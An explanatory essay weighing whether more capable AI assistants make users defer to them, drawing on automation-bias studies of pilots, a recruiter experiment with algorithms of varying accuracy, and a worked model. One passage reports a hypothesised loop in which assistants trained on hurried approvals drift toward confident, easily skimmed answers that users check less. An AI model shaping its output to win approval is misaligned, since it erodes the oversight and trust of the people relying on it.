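# Does a more capable AI assistant make people defer to it, however it behaves?

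## The argument that a better assistant makes people defer, step by step

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to answer questions, draft documents and recommend decisions, and they must decide how much of the output to check. Some writers expect people to check less as the assistants improve, and eventually to lose the ability to do the work themselves. The strongest version of the claim adds that no training or good behavior by the assistant could prevent this, because the assistant being better than its user is enough to cause it.

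Stein's essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, whose byline also lists ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, gives an everyday example in which an office worker pastes a contract clause into an assistant and asks whether it is enforceable. The assistant replies with a confident explanation that cites legal precedent, along with a small notice advising the user to verify it with a professional. The worker skims the answer and sends an email based on it.

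Suppose the answer was correct, and so are the next twenty. The argument then runs like this:

1. The assistant is more often right than its user, it writes more fluently, and it is always available.
2. Checking an answer costs effort, and the wider the gap between assistant and user, the fewer mistakes that effort turns up.
3. So the user checks less.
4. Judgment that people do not exercise weakens.
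5. The gap therefore widens, and the cycle repeats.
6. Nothing in premises 1 to 5 refers to how the assistant behaves.

If all six hold, an honest and modest assistant would wear down its users as surely as a flattering one.

Writers on this subject use several terms loosely, and the contract clause example helps distinguish them. *Capability asymmetry* is the gap between how well the assistant does a task and how well its user does it alone. The worker's use of the explanation in her email is *reliance*, whether or not she looked up the precedents first. It is *deference* if she adopts the assistant's answer in place of her own judgment. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) similarly distinguishes treating an AI's output as one reason among others from letting it replace one's own reasons. This distinction doesn't settle when replacement is rational.

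*Over-reliance* is narrower, and means that the worker follows the assistant when it is wrong and she could have done better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word for any trust beyond what a system can do, which would also cover a novice who had no better answer of her own. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect other evidence, either by acting on its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. An *override* occurs when the worker rejects the assistant's answer. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a program's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Over a longer time, the worker may develop *dependence*, meaning that she cannot or will not assess a clause without the assistant, or *loss of judgment*, meaning that her own ability to reach or assess an answer has declined. A lawyer who could still read the clause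 herself but never does is dependent, though her judgment has not yet declined.

### Competence, fluency and availability

Premise 1 runs together three things that affect people in different ways. Competence, meaning how often the answer is right, changes what a check is worth. Say a check takes five minutes and always exposes a mistake if there is one. With an assistant that errs once in ten answers, the user spends 50 minutes for each mistake she finds. With one that errs once in a hundred, she spends 500 minutes, more than eight hours. If she knows too little to recognise half of the mistakes, both figures double. So the asymmetry counts twice, through the assistant's rarer errors and through the user's weaker eye for them. (Checking may still pay. One bad clause can cost a good deal more than eight hours.)

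Fluency is how polished and confident an answer sounds. It doesn't make the answer more accurate, but it removes a sign that the answer might be wrong. Stein argues that people who have no standard of their own for a sound legal answer judge it by whether it reads well. Availability is a separate factor. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026), a paper on how people make sense of large amounts of information, describes the temptation of getting in seconds what would take a person tens of minutes. That temptation would exist even if the assistant were no better than the user, only faster.

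The distinction matters for premise 6 because a developer cannot remove competence without making a worse product, but can change how assured an answer sounds or how soon it appears. Both are part of *assistant behaviour*, which is what training, instructions or interface make the assistant do with a given capability, such as giving hints instead of answers. One kind of change adds *friction*, a step that makes the user think or act before receiving or accepting an answer. If premise 1 depends largely on fluency and availability, then it already depends partly on behaviour. Even if behaviour isn't needed to explain why people defer, changing it may still make them defer less.

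A second ambiguity is whether the gap that matters is the real one or the one the worker perceives. The number of mistakes a check turns up depends on how good the assistant really is, but the worker's decision to check depends on how good she thinks it is, the *perceived* capability asymmetry. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) illustrates the real gap with GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer roughly 65% correctly. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, and an office worker can infer little from a score on science questions about how well an assistant handles contract clauses.

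The perceived gap in ability can also change while the real gap stays the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that human-like features may encourage users to treat a system as a competent partner and defer to it. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) also warns of excessive deference to agents that people *perceive* as having superhuman intellect. Conversely, someone who uses a far better machine but does not believe it is better has no reason, by premise 3, to stop checking it.

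Premise 4 is intuitive but unsettled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls it an open question whether reduced practice leads to durable skill loss, and for which users and tasks. The World Economic Forum article illustrates the premise with a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when she would lose the feel for a strategic omission.

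Premise 5 is more speculative still. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses equations in which machine capability changes how people's reasoning and accumulated knowledge contribute to each other. Under some settings, the stable level of human ability disappears once reasoning contributes too little to knowledge. The model also allows for AI that improves human cognition. Jolakoski and colleagues treat the feedback as a hypothesis because existing studies do not establish a decline that persists after the assistance ends.

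However, the cycle does not depend on premise 4. The gap also widens when the user's judgment stays the same and the developer releases a better model. That would be enough to produce less checking and more dependence.

### Three views of what the gap does

The inevitability view, as one might call it, is that people defer to a better assistant whatever it does. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expressed it in a 2018 essay that e-flux excerpts, writing that people may give up authority because "we will learn from experience to trust the algorithms more than our own feelings". In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he welcomes algorithms that drive cars, which he thinks might prevent some 90 percent of traffic accidents, but worries about algorithms that decide what people study, whom they marry and how they vote. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to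 AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny make the related claim that avoiding deference becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as systems grow more capable. But they are writing about handing AI risk management over to AIs, and the pressure they describe comes at least partly from competition, which is different from the tedium of checking.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, turn something close to premises 2, 3 and 5 into an economic model. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A person's effort to learn produces some of each. The AI gives advice only about the person's circumstances, so the more accurate it is, the less she gains by learning and the less she adds to general knowledge. She is better off at first, but general knowledge shrinks,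 and once the AI passes a certain accuracy, the model's only steady state is one with no general knowledge.

All of this depends on people putting much less effort into learning when the AI meets their immediate needs. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a response to the model, objects that summaries of the model often omit this condition, and that professional norms, curiosity or institutional obligation can keep effort up. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that issued the paper, similarly says that AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training.

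What can a developer do, in this model? Acemoglu and colleagues propose deliberately blurring the AI's advice, which the Stone Center describes as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. This is the inevitability view at its most exact, because the remedy on the assistant's side is to make it less helpful. Yet blurring the advice of a capable model is itself a change in assistant behaviour. Even here, then, behaviour can alter the outcome, provided it withholds some of the help. (The model also concerns what a community knows, which may fall while a given worker's skill does not.)

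On the pressure view, capability pushes people towards deference, and the assistant's behaviour can strengthen or weaken that push. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, come close to premises 3 and 4 with the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an operator's skills and awareness fade as the system does more, leaving the operator least prepared when they have to step in. But they think the effect can be countered. An interface can prompt users to record their own view before they see the AI's, or hold back a consequential action until the user has verified it. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the task unaided.

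Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the assistant's behaviour could become part of the cycle. Developers train systems partly on users' approval. Tired users approve quickly, and training on those approvals can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which users then check even less. They present this as a potential loop, and if it occurs, premise 6 misdescribes how assistants develop, because the assistant's conduct gets worse as its users pay less attention.

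The World Economic Forum article falls somewhere between these two views. Its author writes, "Capability and oversight risk rise together." The author's remedies are institutional and leave little for the assistant itself to do. One is structured practice without the system, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give conduct a larger role in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic intends its assistant Claude to have. They write that as AIs become more capable than humans, "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us" (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). By this reasoning, good conduct matters more as the gap in capability widens, but it is not obvious that good conduct makes deference rarer. People have less reason to check an assistant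 they can trust, so honesty might make deference both safer and more common.

The design view puts most of the blame on the product. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, single out "zero-friction" interfaces that deliver one polished conclusion, which readers mistake for an accurate one. They write that "frictionless AI does not scaffold System 2; it actively bypasses it". System 2 is psychologists' term for slow deliberation, as opposed to quick intuition. They reject the idea that the more a machine does, the less its user must think. A system could do most of the analysis and still show the worker two conflicting readings of her clause, which she would have to settle. They distinguish this kind of friction from clutter and delay, which only annoy people. The paper is a proposal, and much of the measurement it calls for has yet to be done.

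David Autor, an economist, and James Manyika, a Google executive, make a milder version of the argument in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI*. They write that whether AI automates a task or collaborates on it varies "depending on how we design it and how someone chooses to use it", which leaves part of the outcome to the user.

### Evidence that would decide between them

An experiment could give two groups the same task and the same interface, with answers in the same tone, and vary only how often the answers are right. If people with the better assistant checked less, that would suggest capability has an effect of its own, which would be evidence against a strict design view. Both groups would need to receive some wrong answers, because a person who accepts a right answer may have reached it herself. Comparing an old chatbot with a new one would not show much about capability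 alone, since the new one probably also writes better and may answer faster.

The reverse experiment keeps the model the same and varies its behaviour. One version gives answers, while another gives hints, expresses doubt or waits for the user's own attempt. The inevitability view predicts the same deference in both groups, so a clear difference would count heavily against premise 6. Telling the pressure view from the design view is harder, because both predict a difference but not the same amount of remaining deference. Varying capability and behaviour in the same study and comparing the sizes of their effects would help. To test premise 4, researchers have to take the assistant away and test people alone, against others who never had it. For premise 5, they have to do this repeatedly over a long period.

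People who work with a machine that is plainly better than they are, but keep overruling it or maintaining their own skill, are also evidence against the claim that a gap in ability is enough to cause deference. This evidence is weaker if they believe the machine is no better than they are, because a gap they perceived could still be enough. The strongest evidence against the view that deference is inevitable would be people who know the machine is better, can consult it at any moment, and still work out their own answers.

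## Pilots and automated warnings: deference to a machine that does not converse

Psychologists studied deference to machines for decades before anyone could hold a real conversation with one. Much of the early work concerns cockpit aids, which monitor an aircraft's systems and display a short message when something needs attention. These aids have no personality and cannot flatter the pilot or argue with her, so if people over-rely on them, over-reliance can occur without conversation.

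### Students with perfect gauges

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students use a basic flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press.

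According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, the aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, and for another six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students had every reason to ignore the aid when the gauges or map contradicted it.

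| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

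This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the students were able to read the gauges themselves. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, unaided students performed better, which fits the events where the aid failed, but Skitka gives the aided students the higher total. The aided students contributed little to that total, since a student who obeyed every message and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, less than a point below their actual average.

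The capability gap was small, about four points between the aid's 88 and the unaided students' 84, and the perceived gap was probably no larger. The aid's recommendations were right 94% of the time, but the students' average guess was 82%. They followed the aid, which they thought was wrong almost one time in five, over gauges that all of them remembered were accurate. The aid mostly offered convenience, since its message saved them from looking at the gauges.

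Students' opinions of the aid were still somewhat related to how they used it. Those who thought it gave more bad recommendations followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and those who felt it let them offload responsibility followed more (0.66). But they answered these questions after the session, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just behaved.

### Professional pilots

Trained pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. This is hard to defend as caution, because the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire,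 and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

That trial, as the magazine describes it, had no comparison group. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that had one. When an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was *not* on fire, 75% of them complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automation tripled the error rate.

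In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots who flew highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. A pilot who remembers seeing a confirming gauge will sincerely report that he checked, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how often they verify a machine's output. The more experienced pilots in the study were also more likely to miss events the automation had not signaled.

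### An aid that performs steadily

Skitka's experiment compared having an aid with having none, so it couldn't show how an aid's track record affects its user. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) varied that record in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people fly a simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

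After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one, but only when they had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently with either system.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports more of the numbers, from a 24-person version of the experiment. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them at the high setting and nine at the low setting, leaving the rest for the human. After the fourth block, people with the alternating system were catching more than 80% of its failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group improved, but still didn't reach the level of the others.

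To explain why steady performance would make people inattentive, the researchers borrowed an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. A user has a reason to reconsider when an aid suddenly gets worse, but if it performs steadily, her attention drifts to work that seems to need it more. On this reading, steady good performance lowers monitoring by itself, without any reassuring message, which is close to what the inevitability view claims.

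In the 24-person experiment, however, people monitored the constant system about equally badly whether it caught 14 malfunctions and missed two or caught nine and missed seven. Under premise 2 of the argument, they should have monitored the less reliable version better, because checking is much more worthwhile when there are seven missed faults to find. The result suggests that people stopped looking because the system was predictable, even if it wasn't especially good. But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of competence, and neither version came close to being right 99% of the time. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, so some of the "complacency" came from following instructions.

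Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" warned of operators' fading skills and also explained why monitoring is a bad job to give a person. A designer automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator also needs more training than before, because she gets less daily practice. The simulator sessions lasted about two hours at most, which is too short to test whether skills fade. Researchers have since studied that question in doctors who use AI.

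### Training, warnings and accountability

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that experts as well as novices are susceptible, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This suggests that people don't over-rely on an aid simply because they don't know better.

Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests that one kind of training can at least reduce over-reliance on an automated aid. She tested 144 students in the same simulator, some alone and some in pairs. She told some of them that they must verify every recommendation, and for half of the participants the aid displayed the word "Verify" with each recommendation. Neither the instruction, the display nor a second crew member made a detectable difference. Training helped when it explained that people tend to over-rely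 on such aids, and in which two ways. Students who received this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

The "Verify" label resembles the small notice under the contract explanation that advises the office worker to consult a professional. The label was the only thing in that experiment that changed what the aid itself displayed, and it had no measurable effect.

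Holding people accountable worked better. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in an experiment Skitka and her colleagues published in 2000, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Making them answer only for how well they tracked the target didn't help. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

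The evidence from pilots is weaker. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

On the inevitability view, an assistant's being better than its user is enough *alone* to make the user defer. The accountability experiments are evidence against this, because people with equally reliable aids made different numbers of errors depending on what they were held accountable for. But the experiments don't refute premise 6, because the experimenters changed what people were accountable for while the aid behaved as before. A manager could make the same change, but the developer of an assistant mostly can't.

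Parasuraman and Manzey's own review provides better evidence against premise 6. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the review found more automation bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis, and more when the aid doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case. Recommending actions and indicating confidence are both assistant behaviour, even in a machine that can't hold a conversation.

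### A mental shortcut or misplaced trust?

Researchers have long given two explanations of why a person follows a message that her gauges contradict, and Jovchevski and colleagues contrast them. On the cognitive-heuristic account, she uses the message as a mental shortcut to save the effort of searching for evidence, so she never sees the gauge that contradicts it. On the overtrust account, she believes the machine is more reliable than it is, and may follow it even after reading the gauge. Jovchevski and colleagues call it *weak* automation bias when a person follows the machine without looking for other evidence, and *strong* automation bias when she follows it despite having seen contrary evidence.

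If the pilot uses the message as a shortcut, showing her the contrary evidence should remove most of the error, but if she trusts the machine too much, the error should persist until her opinion of the machine changes.

Skitka tested this with a questionnaire. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story. Each version stated how often the computer and the gauges were right. Siding with the computer scored +1 and siding with the gauges scored −1, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. That favours the shortcut account, although people using real machines are seldom told how reliable the machine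 and the alternative are.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues as evidence of strong automation bias. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI, which made 38 of the estimates worse and 29 better. The experts had already made their own assessment, so failure to look can't explain why they changed it.

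A reviewer of the 2026 paper objected that an expert who is unsure of her estimate may be rational to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system merits, however unsure the person is. That is a reasonable definition, but it doesn't settle this case. The experts couldn't know in advance which changes would help, and a split of 38 to 29 is close to what coin tosses would produce.

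An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, is more convincing. Participants judged from another player's record how likely he was to cooperate in a game of trust. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated with him when they received no advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

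People probably defer to a computer both because they believe it makes better decisions and because they don't make the effort to check it, depending on how hard the contrary information is to find. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in Skitka's earlier work, believing that computers make better decisions strongly predicted compliance when that information was easy to see, but attention and effort mattered more when people had to search for it.

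The accounts also differ on what happens as machines improve. If people's trust stays the same, overtrust should become rarer, because a better machine deserves more trust. The shortcut becomes more tempting, because checking turns up fewer mistakes. The inevitability view therefore gets its support from the shortcut account. That account also suggests that the assistant could help by displaying the contrary evidence where the user can't miss it.

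### From warning messages to an assistant one questions

The results on missed events don't carry over directly to someone who asks an assistant about a contract clause, because she has chosen the question and is reading the answer, not waiting for an alarm. The nearest equivalent is an answer that leaves something out. If the assistant explains the clause she pasted but doesn't mention that another clause cancels it, she may never look at the other clause.

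The results on wrong recommendations carry over better. Checking a recommendation in the simulator took only a glance, because the correct answer was on the same screen, yet students still followed most of the bad ones. Looking up a legal precedent takes far longer, and the office worker may not understand it when she finds it.

However, the students also had to manage a joystick, and Parasuraman's participants monitored very well when they had nothing else to do. An office worker with no other tasks might too. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, such as looking for cancer in scans. The cockpit results also don't show how money or immediate correction would affect someone consulting a chatbot. Later experiments with reasoning puzzles have tested this.

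A conversational assistant can also explain itself, but this may not be an advantage over a warning message. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) told participants that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as the participants had. Participants trusted the aid more when the researchers also explained why it might err.

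## Recruiters given a better or a worse algorithm

Parasuraman's 24-person experiment was too small to settle whether people check a machine less because it is better. Dell'Acqua tested this with a larger group of professionals in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He kept the form of the advice the same and varied how often it was right.

He hired 181 recruiters from an online platform for freelancers and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew which candidates were good at mathematics. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

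A quarter of the recruiters worked without an algorithm. The others saw a recommendation for each candidate from an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The two imperfect algorithms were prediction programs, not chatbots, and came from an earlier study in which some 400 software engineers competed to predict the same test scores. The "perfect" one passed on the true scores. Recruiters knew their algorithm's accuracy from the instructions, which gave it as "more than 99%" for the perfect one. They judged four applications alone, practised on eight with the algorithm and feedback, and then judged the 32 that counted. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162.

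Each group's figure in the table is the average for recruiters without an algorithm plus that group's estimated difference from it. Clicks are the sections of an application that a recruiter opened. The last row combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

| | No algorithm | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions matching the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
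| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They didn't open detectably more of the application (p = 0.29), so they may have spent the extra time weighing the recommendation against what they had read.

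The table shows that a mediocre algorithm made people work harder than usual, so "falling asleep" is an odd description of the other groups. People with the 85% algorithm and people who knew that their algorithm was almost never wrong took about as long as people with none, and opened as many sections. Those with the almost perfect algorithm still rejected 15% of its recommendations. If a wide gap in ability were enough to stop people from looking, this group should have stopped, although they were freelancers working for a client who had mentioned future jobs, which may have kept them diligent.

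The figures for following the algorithm are harder to interpret because they include decisions the recruiters would have made anyway. Two judges who are right 72% and 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree in about 61% of cases. Recruiters who ignored the weaker algorithm should therefore have matched it more often than the 53% in the table. Given their accuracy, 53% would mean that they rejected roughly 95% of its wrong recommendations and 31% of its right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested ways of presenting advice that was also 75% accurate, people rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. It is hard to believe that the recruiters were so much more discerning. They probably did follow the better algorithm more, but the size of the difference is somewhat suspect.

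The experiment became well known for its finding that recruiters with the worse algorithm made better assessments. On interview decisions they were ahead by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the confidence-weighted measure they were ahead by about 0.2 points out of ten (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further statistical controls). Dell'Acqua attributes the advantage to the more experienced recruiters, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether experienced and inexperienced recruiters differed. He also writes in the abstract that people with the worse algorithm learned to work with it and improved, but their advantage over unaided recruiters was about the same in both halves of the task.

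### A model in which better advice does harm

Dell'Acqua had predicted this result from a simple model. Each candidate is either strong or weak, and the algorithm gives her a score *s* between 0 and 1. If the algorithm's precision is *a*, strong candidates' scores have density *a*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹ and weak candidates' scores have density *a*·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹. When *a* is 1, the scores are just noise. As *a* grows, strong candidates' scores cluster near 1 and weak candidates' scores near 0.

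Say half of the candidates are strong. An algorithm that recommends everyone with a score above ½ will reject a strong candidate with probability (½)ᵃ and accept a weak one equally often, so on its own it is right in 1 − (½)ᵃ of cases. A recruiter who sees the score can work out the probability *P* that the candidate is strong:

*P* = *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

She can go by the score or make an effort. A correct decision is worth 1, and making an effort subtracts *C*. Effort always finds the truth in this model, so it is worth 1 − *C*. Going by the score is worth *P* if she interviews the candidate and 1 − *P* if she doesn't. Effort is therefore worth more only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, which means the algorithm has left her unsure enough.

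Take *C* = 0.2, and let *t* be the score at which *P* reaches 0.8. The odds there are four to one, so

(*t* / (1 − *t*))ᵃ⁻¹ = 4

This gives *t* = 0.8 when *a* is 2, 0.67 when *a* is 3 and 0.59 when *a* is 5. The more precise the algorithm, the less extreme a score she needs to be convinced. By symmetry, *P* falls to 0.2 at a score of 1 − *t*. She makes no effort when the score is above *t* or below 1 − *t*, which is true for a share 1 − *t*ᵃ + (1 − *t*)ᵃ of candidates. She makes a mistake only if a weak candidate scores above *t* or a strong one below 1 − *t*, which happens in (1 − *t*)ᵃ of cases. Joint accuracy, meaning how often she is right with the algorithm's help, is therefore 1 − (1 − *t*)ᵃ. For *a* = 2 that is 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

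| Precision *a* | Algorithm alone is right | Recruiter makes no effort | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 96.0% |
| 2.74 | 85% | 68% | 95.9% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 74% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 94% | 98.8% |

Joint accuracy would be 100% with a worthless algorithm (*a* = 1), because she would check every candidate, and also with a perfect one, which would require no effort from her. It is lower in between, so a more precise AI can lead to worse decisions, which is the theorem.

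The dip in joint accuracy is small, though. The second row corresponds to the better of the two imperfect algorithms in the experiment. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 75% to 85% cuts the share of candidates she checks from 60% to 32%, but lowers joint accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Whether joint accuracy falls or rises also depends on the cost of effort. It falls from 99.0% to 98.4% with *C* = 0.1, but rises from 91.0% to 92.9% with *C* = 0.3. So the model gives a strong reason to expect less effort with a better algorithm, but a much weaker reason to expect worse decisions.

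Most of the harm comes from the assumption that effort never fails. Suppose that effort carries the same 0.2 penalty but finds the truth only nine times in ten, whatever the score. Effort is then worth 0.7, so the recruiter checks only when the algorithm's answer is less than 70% likely to be right. Joint accuracy is 87.0% with the 75% algorithm and 90.9% with the 85% one, so the better algorithm helps by about four points. Real recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own, which suggests that even nine in ten is generous for this task. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume effort never fails, and says that the tension would remain without this assumption. There is still a dip in joint accuracy, but it can lie below the range of algorithm accuracy that anyone is choosing between.

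His second theorem, that underrating the algorithm never makes decisions worse, depends on the same assumption. Underrating the algorithm makes the recruiter check more, and in the model checking never leads to a mistake. But in the experiment, people who overruled the perfect algorithm were wrong every time.

People also cut back on effort in other models. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), under one simple set of assumptions about how effort pays off, people work at full effort until the assistance passes a threshold of reliability. They then abruptly do less, and output drops.

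### Collins's criticism

In a blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Jason Collins (2024) regards the accuracy of interview decisions as about the same whether recruiters had no algorithm, the weaker one or the better one. The case for worse decisions then depends on the confidence-weighted measure and a p-value close to 0.05, and he doubts that the result would replicate.

Collins's second objection is that the recruiters would have done as well or better by doing nothing. Those with the 75% algorithm ended up at 75%, so their interventions cancelled out. Those with the 85% algorithm brought it down to 74% by intervening. Collins concludes that the recruiters intervened too much, and that an employer should leave them out of a simple prediction task like this one. This is a fair reading of the numbers. The experiment also can't show much over-reliance in the strict sense, since the recruiters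 on their own were no better than either algorithm. The larger loss in the 85% group came from rejecting good recommendations.

The third objection concerns how the algorithms were described to the recruiters. Those given the better one read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the company was "very pleased" with it. Those given the weaker one read that it had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes, and that the company was "pleased". Collins suspects that the percentages made no difference but that the wording may have. Recruiters could hardly have learned from the practice round which algorithm they had, since over eight applications the weaker one would be expected to make six correct recommendations and the better one about seven.

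If he is right about the words, the recruiters would have been responding to how the algorithm was presented, and the perceived gap would have changed more than the real one. The experiment would then support a different conclusion about assistants, that a developer could keep users more alert by describing a product more soberly, without making it less accurate.

The difference in time stands despite the first two objections. Collins is more optimistic about the time and effort results than about accuracy, though the effort result, measured by clicks, doesn't look any stronger than the accuracy result. But his third objection applies to time as well, so it's still unclear what made people spend longer.

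Retellings have been less careful. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that the group with the "Bad" AI outperformed the group with the "Good" one. Ethan Mollick, in a passage from his book *Co-Intelligence* that Collins quotes, adds that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than recruiters with no AI. In the data, recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those with none, although that difference could also be due to chance.

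### Do stated numbers change what people do?

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested something close to Collins's hunch. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and had to pick the one telling the truth. They then saw an AI adviser's guess, which came from GPT-4, and could switch to it. The researchers selected the guesses so that the adviser was right in one, two or three of the five transcripts, and only some participants learned how many.

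| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

When the accuracy was hidden, people relied on all three advisers about equally. They expected each to be right about 60% of the time, and they couldn't find out otherwise because nobody told them which guesses were correct. Stating the accuracy did change their behaviour, so Collins's hunch can't be true of numbers in general. But stating 40% rather than 20% had no detectable effect on switching. The ten-point difference between the recruiters' algorithms may well have been too small to matter.

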